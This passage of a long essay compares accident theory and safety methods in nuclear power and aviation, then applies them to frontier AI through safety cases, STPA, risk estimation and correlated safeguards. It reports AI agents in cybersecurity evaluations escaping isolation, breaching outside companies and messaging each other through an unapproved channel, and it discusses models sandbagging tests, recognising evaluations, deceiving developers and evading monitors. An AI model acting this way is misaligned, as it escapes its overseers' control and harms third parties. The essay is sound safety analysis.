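However, engineers can choose how many parts affect one another. If they divide the same plant into ten groups of 100 parts, and faults in one group cannot combine with faults in another, only 1.6 million sets remain and the accidents happen about once in 600 years. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) makes this objection to Perrow, pointing out that he gave each industry a single level of complexity and coupling, although designs within an industry differ. He placed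 aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred some of his ratings from the accident records they were supposed to explain.

Three Mile Island, Perrow's leading example, fits his theory less well than it seems. Its operators did face interactions they could not see. But Downer, following Perrow's logic, argues that a normal accident is so unlikely a coincidence that it should rarely happen twice, and that the exact circumstances of Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years. Almost the same sequence had occurred at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. Two events so close together suggest a common weakness in the design and the training, which somebody could have fixed.

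Qantas 72 is a better example. Brief false readings and a sensible rule for ignoring them together caused a dive that the pilots had no time to prevent. But Airbus then removed the flaw by changing the algorithm, which suggests that any particular accident may be preventable even if complex systems will always have some.

*Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) concluded that some systems are too dangerous to exist because no effort can make them safe. Fukushima is weak support for this, since the main cause was fairly simple. The water rose above the ground where the switchgear stood. A stronger argument would rest on how much harm a meltdown does, which matters regardless of how complex the cause is.

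### What tests can miss

Downer agrees with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable, but for a different reason. Every test leaves things out, and engineers have to judge which omissions matter. Philosophers call this the *problem of relevance*. When engine makers fire dead birds into a running engine, for instance, they use freshly killed ones because thawed birds have lost moisture. Downer (2017) reports in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts still argue about the species, number and speed of the birds. They could run more tests to settle these questions, but those tests would require further judgements about what matters.

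If engineers misunderstand how a system works, they may design it wrongly and also leave the factor they misunderstood out of the test. Downer calls the resulting failures epistemic accidents and contrasts them with Perrow's normal accidents.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A chance combination of minor faults | A reasonable belief that is false |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
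| Likely to happen again if nothing changes | No | Yes |
| What engineers learn from it | Little | A good deal |

On the last two criteria, Three Mile Island looks more like an epistemic accident than a normal accident. It closely resembled an earlier event, and the industry learned from it and rewrote its procedures.

The Comet supports Downer's account. De Havilland's engineers believed that a strong cabin would not crack, so they had no reason to worry about testing a section they had already overloaded. The test seemed to confirm their belief. A second aircraft broke up within three months of the first, probably from the same cause, as Downer's theory would predict.

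The 787 battery fits the pattern less well. Engineers could have noticed the missing ground wire using existing knowledge of batteries, and reviewers who had worked on car batteries might well have seen the error.

Downer argues that no procedure will find every error, which is hard to dispute. It doesn't follow that any particular error was impossible to find, though he sometimes draws that conclusion too quickly, as he did with Aloha 243. He is more careful in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019), where he accepts that better practice can greatly reduce the number of accidents and calls Fukushima an epistemic accident "at least in part". He concedes that the label suits the plant's original design better than the decision to leave it unprotected as the science changed.

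### Noticing a warning and acting on it

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were more hopeful than Perrow. They and their colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. People in these organisations worry about small failures and distrust simple explanations. They also let whoever knows the situation best make urgent decisions, so the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can call off a landing.

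Three Mile Island supports the idea that habits such as paying attention to weak signals matter, because the warnings of Babcock & Wilcox's engineers never reached the operators. At Chernobyl, however, the reactor's designers already knew about the flaw in the rods and lacked the will to fix it, so closer attention would not have helped much.

The Chernobyl crew also shows the risk of leaving decisions to the people on the spot, because they changed the test as they went along without knowing what their rods could do. Leveson and colleagues argue that the sailor's authority to stop a landing works because stopping one is nearly always safe on an uncrowded ocean. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues also question whether the habits explain the good records, since the researchers mostly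 studied organisations that were already successful. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", but the engineers in the table were missing an important piece of that knowledge.

Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Each safe return made the damage easier to accept, until engineers treated it as normal rather than as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

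Alaska Airlines Flight 261 shows how this can work in maintenance. The MD-80 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A large screw and nut moved the aircraft's horizontal tail, and the airline had to grease the threads and regularly measure their wear. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the intervals between these tasks grew.

| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
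|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | 9,550 |

The figures for the 1960s are the manufacturer's recommendations. From 1985 on, no step increased either interval by more than about 60 percent, and regulators accepted the changes. But the greasing interval ended up at least seven times as long as the original, and the threads eventually wore out. Dekker calls this *drift into failure*. He thinks it happens because an airline can immediately measure what it saves by doing less maintenance, but cannot measure how much safety it has lost.

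The Air France and UPS cases show the same pattern. Airbus kept its classification of lost airspeed, and Boeing kept its judgement about the MD-11's engine mount, because the earlier failures had all ended safely. In 2014 Boeing also obtained a 47 percent increase in the interval before the first detailed inspection of the lugs, about as large as the increases at Alaska Airlines.

Dekker goes further and doubts that incident reports can do much more for airlines that are already very safe, because normal work precedes their accidents. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines often greased the screw outdoors at night, reaching through a panel barely wide enough for one hand, and nobody would have reported that as an incident. His warning about relying on reports alone is fair, but the Air France and UPS crashes did follow a series of reported incidents, and the reports would have been more useful if somebody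 had examined them together and asked why the failures kept happening.

Downer, by contrast, argues that the *Challenger* engineers could not have known beforehand which deviations were dangerous, because many parts of any complex machine behave slightly differently from what their designers predicted. This is a reasonable defence of people facing one odd measurement, but it is weaker once the same part has misbehaved repeatedly in the same way.

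### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson thinks both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers put too much emphasis on parts failing. A system can cause an accident even when every part does what its designers specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software had both worked as specified.

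Her approach, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as keeping the system within limits. Analysts first write down the limits, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. They then identify who or what enforces each one, from computers and pilots to managers and regulators. Each controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls and feedback to keep that picture up to date. Analysts look for ways the picture could become wrong.

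For the 737 MAX, the analysis might go as follows:

1. The limit is that the stabilizer must never push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter.
2. Two controllers move the stabilizer, MCAS and the pilots.
3. MCAS relies on one sensor for its picture of the aircraft, and the pilots' picture does not include MCAS.
4. If the sensor is wrong, the alarms tell the pilots about a stall and unreliable speeds, which draws their attention away from the stabilizer.
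5. The FAA's picture of the risk depends on tests that did not include those alarms.

Each of these facts was available before the first crash, so an analyst could have found the problem without predicting what would make the sensor fail. But Boeing could have learned how many crews would cope only by running realistic trials.

This kind of analysis would have helped less with the Comet. An analyst could have required that the cabin not crack in service and asked how anyone would detect a crack, which might have led to more inspections. But the engineers misjudged how long the metal would last, and a better diagram of who controlled what would not have corrected their estimate.

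Leveson and colleagues applied the method to NASA's plans to return people to the Moon. They found that trying to speed up development would improve the schedule by less than 2 percent, because of extra rework, and make the design considerably less safe. Such results show that the method can handle large organisations. They are weaker evidence that it can predict accidents, since the people who developed it did the analysis, and nobody compared its predictions with what happened later.

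### Allowing for hindsight

Everyone who writes about these accidents knows how they ended, so they are prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. This bias makes earlier signs look clearer than they were.

Boeing sends the FAA roughly 4,000 reports each year. Suppose ten of them reveal a flaw that could destroy an aircraft, and a good reviewer recognises nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The reviewer would flag nine real dangers and raise about 200 false alarms. Investigators working backwards from a crash find the report that mattered without having to deal with those false alarms.

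The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* observes that people had often warned of air and space disasters before they happened. That is true of many cases, but a list of disasters leaves out the warnings that weren't followed by one.

One way to reduce the bias is to count only warnings from people who recognised the danger at the time and recorded it where the responsible organisation could act. The organisations' own experts clearly gave such warnings before Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the 737 MAX crashes, early enough for the organisations to act on them.

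Nobody seems to have predicted the failures in the 787 battery and UPS 2976 cases, but a more realistic battery test in the first case and a complete list of the broken bearings in the second would probably have led someone to do so. Qantas 72 is harder to judge, because an engineer could have found the flaw by examining the software but would have had thousands of other combinations to examine. The Comet is the best candidate for an error that a competent and honest company could not reasonably have found before the first crash. BOAC could still have prevented the second crash by keeping its Comets on the ground until somebody had explained the first.

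### How airliners became so safe

In 1929 there were 51 fatal commercial aircraft accidents, about one for every million miles flown. Downer notes in his *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. If tests are as limited as he believes, the improvement since 1929 needs an explanation.

Downer's answer is that airliners became safe mainly through use. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so a new airliner closely resembles older ones with known records. Manufacturers adopted fly-by-wire controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airlines fly these similar aircraft for so many hours that even rare weaknesses appear. Investigators then look for the cause, sometimes searching the ocean floor for years, and the correction remains useful because the next design is much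 like the last. Downer thinks regulators can predict a new airliner's reliability because they are really judging how far it departs from its predecessors.

This process removed errors one at a time, and thousands of people died in the accidents that revealed them. A completely new design would have to repeat much of the process.

Several cases support him. On the 787, for example, the battery that failed was a new part of the design with no service record of its own. But a stable design can also mislead people. Boeing kept the 737 MAX close enough to earlier models for pilots to switch without simulator training, which was one reason it left MCAS out of the manual. Decades of experience with the MD-11's engine mount did little good while reports of broken bearings were scattered among airlines, Boeing and the FAA.

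Downer uses Concorde as his main example of what happens when designers abandon the usual pattern. Concorde had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights over the same period. He concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, but one crash is weak evidence for that. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash in a million flights, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate extends down to about one in 2 million. Concorde was probably more dangerous than ordinary airliners, but it made too few flights to show by how much.

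### Why reactors have less experience to learn from

Downer argues that nuclear engineers cannot follow the same path. Even if all of the roughly 400 commercial reactors that existed in 2011 had been running since 1954, they would have accumulated about 200 million hours, a fifteenth of the failure-free hours needed to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Roughly 25,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate as many hours in less than three years.

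Reactors also differ more from one another. Some use ordinary water for cooling, and others use gas or heavy water. Each type has several generations, and builders adapt plants to local earthquake and flood risks. A lesson from one plant may therefore not apply to another.

Airliners do have more service experience, but their advantage is smaller than the raw totals suggest. At an hour and a half per flight, the 737's 232 million flights come to about 350 million hours, which is also too few to confirm a rate of one per billion hours for any single kind of failure. That is more than enough to check the overall limit that Concorde's certifiers started from, one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. Service experience can therefore confirm that the whole aircraft is about as safe as regulators intended, but not that each number in the safety assessment is correct.

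A reactor has also been about as unlikely to melt down in an hour of operation as an air passenger has been to die in an hour of flight. Downer cites an estimate of one serious meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, or about one per 26 million hours. He also cites a 1998 calculation that someone who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash. At two hours per flight, that is about one death per 20 million hours. The comparison favors reactors, because a meltdown can force 100,000 people from their homes and so has to be much rarer to be acceptable.

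A short record can still cast doubt on an optimistic estimate. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. If the estimate had applied to all of them, the chance of three or more core-melt accidents in that time, counting Fukushima as one, would have been about 4 percent.

Nuclear engineers reply that WASH-1400 did not apply to all reactors. It studied American plants, and we can learn little about a pressurized-water reactor from an RBMK without a Western-style containment building. Nuclear experts made similar arguments about other plants after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Downer answers that if accidents at different reactors don't count, their years without accidents cannot count either. He is right that the industry can't count only the accident-free years, but relevance is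 a matter of degree. Operators of other pressurized-water reactors could learn much more from Three Mile Island than the crew of an RBMK could.

A better reply is that engineers can learn from events far more common than meltdowns. Hundreds of plants use similar pumps, valves and diesel generators, so engineers have plenty of data on how often these fail. Operators can also learn from near misses through INPO and precursor studies. A country can also build many reactors to the same design, as France did. All of this makes reactors more like airliners than Downer allows, though he grants that some lessons carry over between plants.

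Such records are most useful for failures that happen often enough to count. They would not have shown how high the sea could rise at Fukushima, and a fleet of identical reactors would share any undiscovered flaw. Downer's suggestions therefore make sense even if the nuclear industry can learn more from experience than he thinks. He wants governments to study the consequences of a meltdown as well as its probability, plan evacuations for large releases, and reconsider building several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the rest.

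## Nuclear and aviation safety methods applied to AI

AI developers have even less experience to learn from than reactor operators, because they release new models every few months and each may behave differently from the last. Researchers have therefore tried to adapt the methods that nuclear and aviation engineers use to judge safety before an accident happens. Most of this work concerns *frontier* AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

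Engineers specify the parts of a reactor, whereas developers train an AI model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it produces good results. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that this leaves developers without a blueprint of the model's internal logic.

### A safety case for an AI model

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to train or release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe.

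Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model and argues that the model is unable to break into a well-defended computer network.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails at realistic attacks | No successes in 300 attempts on practice networks | Real networks are no easier to attack |
| The tests bring out its full ability | Engineers gave it useful tools and extra training | It did not perform badly on purpose |
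| Customers cannot make it more capable | The company keeps the model on its own computers | Nobody steals or retrains it |

By the same calculation as for failure-free testing, 300 failed attempts give 95 percent confidence that the model succeeds less than about once in 100 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 200 would have a 22 percent chance of failing all 300. If customers made 10,000 attempts with that model, about 50 would succeed on average.

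The assumption that the model performed as well as it could is harder to check. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it was able to deliberately underperform in tests of its abilities. Another thousand failed attempts by such a model would add little evidence that it lacked an ability, because deliberate underperformance could explain them all.

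### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. In established industries, they explain, engineers begin the safety case early in development and update it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a model, so their evidence of safety tends to be that tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine maker's safety case relies on years of design decisions as well as tests, and bird-strike tests are only one step in the argument.

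Their own example begins with the goal that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazardous events: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer must provide evidence of controls during development, at release and afterwards. The developer first tries to eliminate the hazard, then reduces the risk. Finally, someone must accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

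The criticism is fair, since a test just before release comes too late to influence most of the design. But design decisions are weaker evidence for an AI model than for an engine. For example, a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data still has to test the model to learn the effect.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend the British principle that companies should reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They think this helps with catastrophes so severe that even a tiny probability looks unacceptable, but that is unclear, because hardly any cost is out of proportion to a practically unlimited harm.

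Nancy Leveson raised an older objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification. She argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could be unsafe. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports her argument. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that people involved in the aircraft's safety case widely assumed it was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

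Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read both a safety case and a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry has rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. These are weak reasons not to try both.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and would rather have companies publish reports on the risks they find instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development, so his criticism applies only to badly made ones. But a better method of argument does not solve two problems that make Greenblatt doubt AI companies will manage to make safety cases that justify high confidence: they would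 have to secure their models against theft and show that the models are not secretly working against them.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI described full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

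卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes OpenAI's guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

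The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. This is directly relevant to the assumption that a model did its best in a test.

The dissent report is a good answer to Leveson, and moving the safety case forward to training partly answers the York researchers. But the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, which should help. The company also showed some willingness to act on bad results the same week, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which internal tests had found to be more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go ahead without permission.

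The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether they would be enough, but thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

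### Hazard analysis with STPA

*STPA* (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of hazard analysis based on Leveson's STAMP, and it comes closer to what she wanted instead of safety cases. It has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of the people, teams and software that control the system, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
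3. For each command, ask what would happen if nobody gave it, or if someone gave it wrongly, at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these errors could occur.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of a safety case. The sketch describes an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks largely by itself) doing research inside an AI company. Several safeguards are supposed to prevent the agent from leaking confidential code.

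One command Mylius examined was the order to shut the agent down. Staff might never give it, give it without good reason, give it too late, or leave the agent off for too long. They might delay because they were under pressure to finish important work or because security staff lacked the authority to overrule research managers. Tests of the model alone would not reveal either cause. Mylius also found that one safeguard could fail unnoticed because, as with the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, nothing checked whether a command had worked.

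Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured discussions may miss. This is plausible, but his study is weak evidence for it because the original sketch was not meant to be complete and no second team analysed the same system with another method. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

The method can take little staff time. In a trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial was about the reliability of services rather than the safety of AI models.

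STPA depends on the diagram showing every connection that matters. Engineers can usually trace the pipes and cables in a power plant, but an AI agent may find ways to communicate that nobody planned.

### Estimating probabilities without failure records

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance. An AI model, however, can cause harm in ways its developers did not foresee. Nuclear analysts also have failure records for pumps and diesel generators, but AI developers have no equivalent, and a model does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates.

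*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sequences of events but replaces the failure rates with rough estimates. Assessors first consider what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from an ability to a possible harm, and backward from a harm to whatever would make it possible. For each risk they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each of which may span a factor of ten. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

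The probabilities therefore come from the assessors' judgement, informed by theory, tests and any experience with similar systems, and they are very uncertain. Suppose a harm requires three steps, and the assessors give each a probability between one in 100 and one in ten. If the steps are independent, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. If a single cause can bring about all three, that probability could be as high as one in ten. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to neglect such dependencies.

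In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) consider probabilistic risk assessment impractical for systems built on large language models, because analysts cannot list every hazard and attackers adapt to the defences.

The two recommend a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that do not require probabilities, such as safety margins, physical separation and early warning. In an earlier trial on a system whose language model sometimes invented facts, 15 percent of the strategies seemed highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31 percent. These ratings show that the catalogue can suggest ideas, but they do not measure how much safer the ideas would make a system.

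AI developers can use both probabilities and firm requirements to manage risk. Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines the two, setting firm requirements for events it considers unacceptable. Aviation, for example, requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable that failure is. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but think that firm guarantees will need models whose workings people can verify.

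Until then, rough bands can help a company decide which risks to study first, much as WASH-1400 could have directed attention to small leaks, but they can't show that a model meets a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours.

### Safeguards that could fail together

AI companies also use defence in depth, and its value depends on whether their safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10 percent if the safeguards always fail together. In the beta-factor model, if 5 percent of each safeguard's failures were shared by all ten, the chance would be about one in 200.

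Dung and Mai then examine seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They ask whether each could fail under any of seven conditions:

- Companies are unwilling to pay what the technique costs in money or performance.
- AI abilities grow extremely large or increase suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
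- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but apply what they learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions under which it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
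| AI feedback | An AI rates answers by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust activity inside the model linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
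| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

These counts come from a table in the paper. In the text, Dung and Mai are more pessimistic about the last two techniques. The first three are easy to add to current models, but they share five of the seven conditions, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering would make a better pair, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is the dangerous use of lessons from training. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general-purpose model that developers had trained through debate.

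They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out safeguards around the model, such as monitoring. It also relies on their judgement of what could go wrong, so it can't show how often two techniques would fail together. Developers could measure this with an experiment like the one Knight and Leveson ran on their 27 programs. They could train copies of a model with different techniques, give the copies the same inputs and count the harmful responses the copies have in common. Such an experiment would still miss a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

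### When test isolation failed

Developers test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by letting it try to attack practice targets, on the assumption that it cannot reach real ones. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which this assumption was false. The Browns Ferry fire and the Chernobyl explosion also began during tests meant to improve safety.

From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August. An STPA analyst would have asked how staff would learn that the evaluation's isolation had failed.

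The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scoring them.

OpenAI also assumed that its riskiest work was the internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning. It explained in August that it had therefore focused its monitoring there, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. In aviation, a low failure classification similarly affects how closely people examine a system.

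On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the company had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic later halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also introduced stricter security for its most capable models and for all work related to cyberattacks. But in September, another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training on its most capable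 models and published its safety-case guidelines about a week later.

By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone and should train frontier models without live internet access. It now uses several layers of isolation and monitors all internal use of models with access to tools. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so engineers can find weaknesses first.

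These changes are sensible, although the account of them is OpenAI's own. The breakout tests also depend on the assumption that a model still in training will not be much better at escaping than the models that tested the barriers, so OpenAI will have to repeat the tests as its models improve. The monitoring works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it intends to do, so OpenAI also measures how reliably its monitors detect bad behaviour from that reasoning and from the model's actions.

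## Which lessons carry over to systems that are not fully understood

Reactors and airliners have often surprised their designers, but the designers usually understood them well enough to predict what a repair would do. Once Soviet engineers accepted that the RBMK's control rods could increase the reactor's power, they could calculate the effect of a longer absorber. AI developers can seldom predict the effect of a change to a model in this way, so safety practices that rely on such predictions may not work for them.

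### What engineers can usually rely on

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he describes how they worked, though he was not on those projects himself. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in which conditions. Their models predicted the whole system's performance from the properties of its components. They collected large amounts of test data to compare with those predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something the models had left out.

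Reactor and aircraft engineers can also learn from service experience if a new design is much like the last. Downer considers this the main reason airliners became so safe.

| What engineers rely on | Reactor or airliner | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | A pump must deliver a set flow within a set time | Developers write long guidelines, but in ordinary language that cannot cover every situation |
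| A model linking parts to behaviour | Engineers can calculate how a pipe's thickness affects its strength | Nobody can calculate from a model's billions of numbers how it will behave in a new situation |
| Tests that resemble use | Usually, with exceptions such as the 787 battery | Often for ordinary tasks, much less for dangerous ones |
| A stable design | New airliners closely resemble old ones | Companies release new models every few months |

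The RBMK's designers had no measurements of its void coefficient below half power, while AI researchers have some insight into their models, but this is a difference of degree. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that a simple statistical method could use the internal activity of six models to help tell test prompts from real ones. But finding that information inside a model doesn't show what the model will do with it.

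### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other engineering fields. He called rejecting these practices wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he imagined a specification hundreds of pages long, setting out required behaviour and acceptable errors for each area of use.

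Byrnes replied that nobody could write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for instance, found and run an innovative company on its own. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist yet. An AI that could do what Bezos did would be valuable because it could come up with ideas that did not exist yet, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance.

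A developer could instead specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks a capable AI that followed only the letter of such rules would find loopholes in any list, however long. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows the spirit of the rules, and such an AI would hardly need a list.

Byrnes still thinks developers will need the practices Achiam recommends. The sensor on the Parker Solar Probe had to work the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, because his colleagues could not test it there beforehand. Developers will likewise have no safe way to test what AGI does when it first has a real chance to seize power. Byrnes admits he does not know how they could understand AGI well enough before then. He suspects the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, and he doubts AI companies have the ability,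 culture or time to do this work. So he and Achiam disagree more about whether anyone can apply these practices to AGI than about their value.

One commenter on the post suggested the more modest aim of making models very reliable at narrow tasks, for example by reaching a 99.99 percent success rate on one kind of hacking task. Vehicle engineers do not solve every problem that cars cause, but their work still makes cars safer. Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h and then driving it fast in cold rain. A model can be reliable in the conditions its developers tested and fail in others. He pointed out that, despite years of work, nobody had made a language model that users could not *jailbreak* (trick into ignoring its rules).

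The Comet and the 787 battery support Byrnes's argument, because both passed tests in conditions that differed from real use. But a company can avoid this difference by allowing a model to do only the kinds of work it has been tested on. This would protect people for as long as companies accepted the limit, and Byrnes expects enormous economic pressure to go beyond it.

Byrnes's argument is mainly about AI that does not exist yet, which he thinks will probably not be a language model. For current models, Achiam's proposal has turned out to be more practical than Byrnes's example suggests. As another commenter noted, companies already write large specifications covering subjects from medical advice to bioweapons. They can train a model on such a document, but they can't show that the model will follow it in every situation.

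### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The works cover the early years of nuclear technology, international strategy, international institutions, and safety regulation within countries. Much of this literature is about weapons and treaties rather than power plants.

The review lists important differences between nuclear technology and AI. Inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. Countries also disagree about the dangers of AI more than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz adds that history happened only once, so nobody can know how a different policy would have turned out. AI is also changing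 so fast that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

Hatz still finds the analogy useful, partly because it can show what will not work. For example, many of the authors doubt that an agency modeled on the IAEA could monitor AI software, and some would instead track the advanced chips that developers need.

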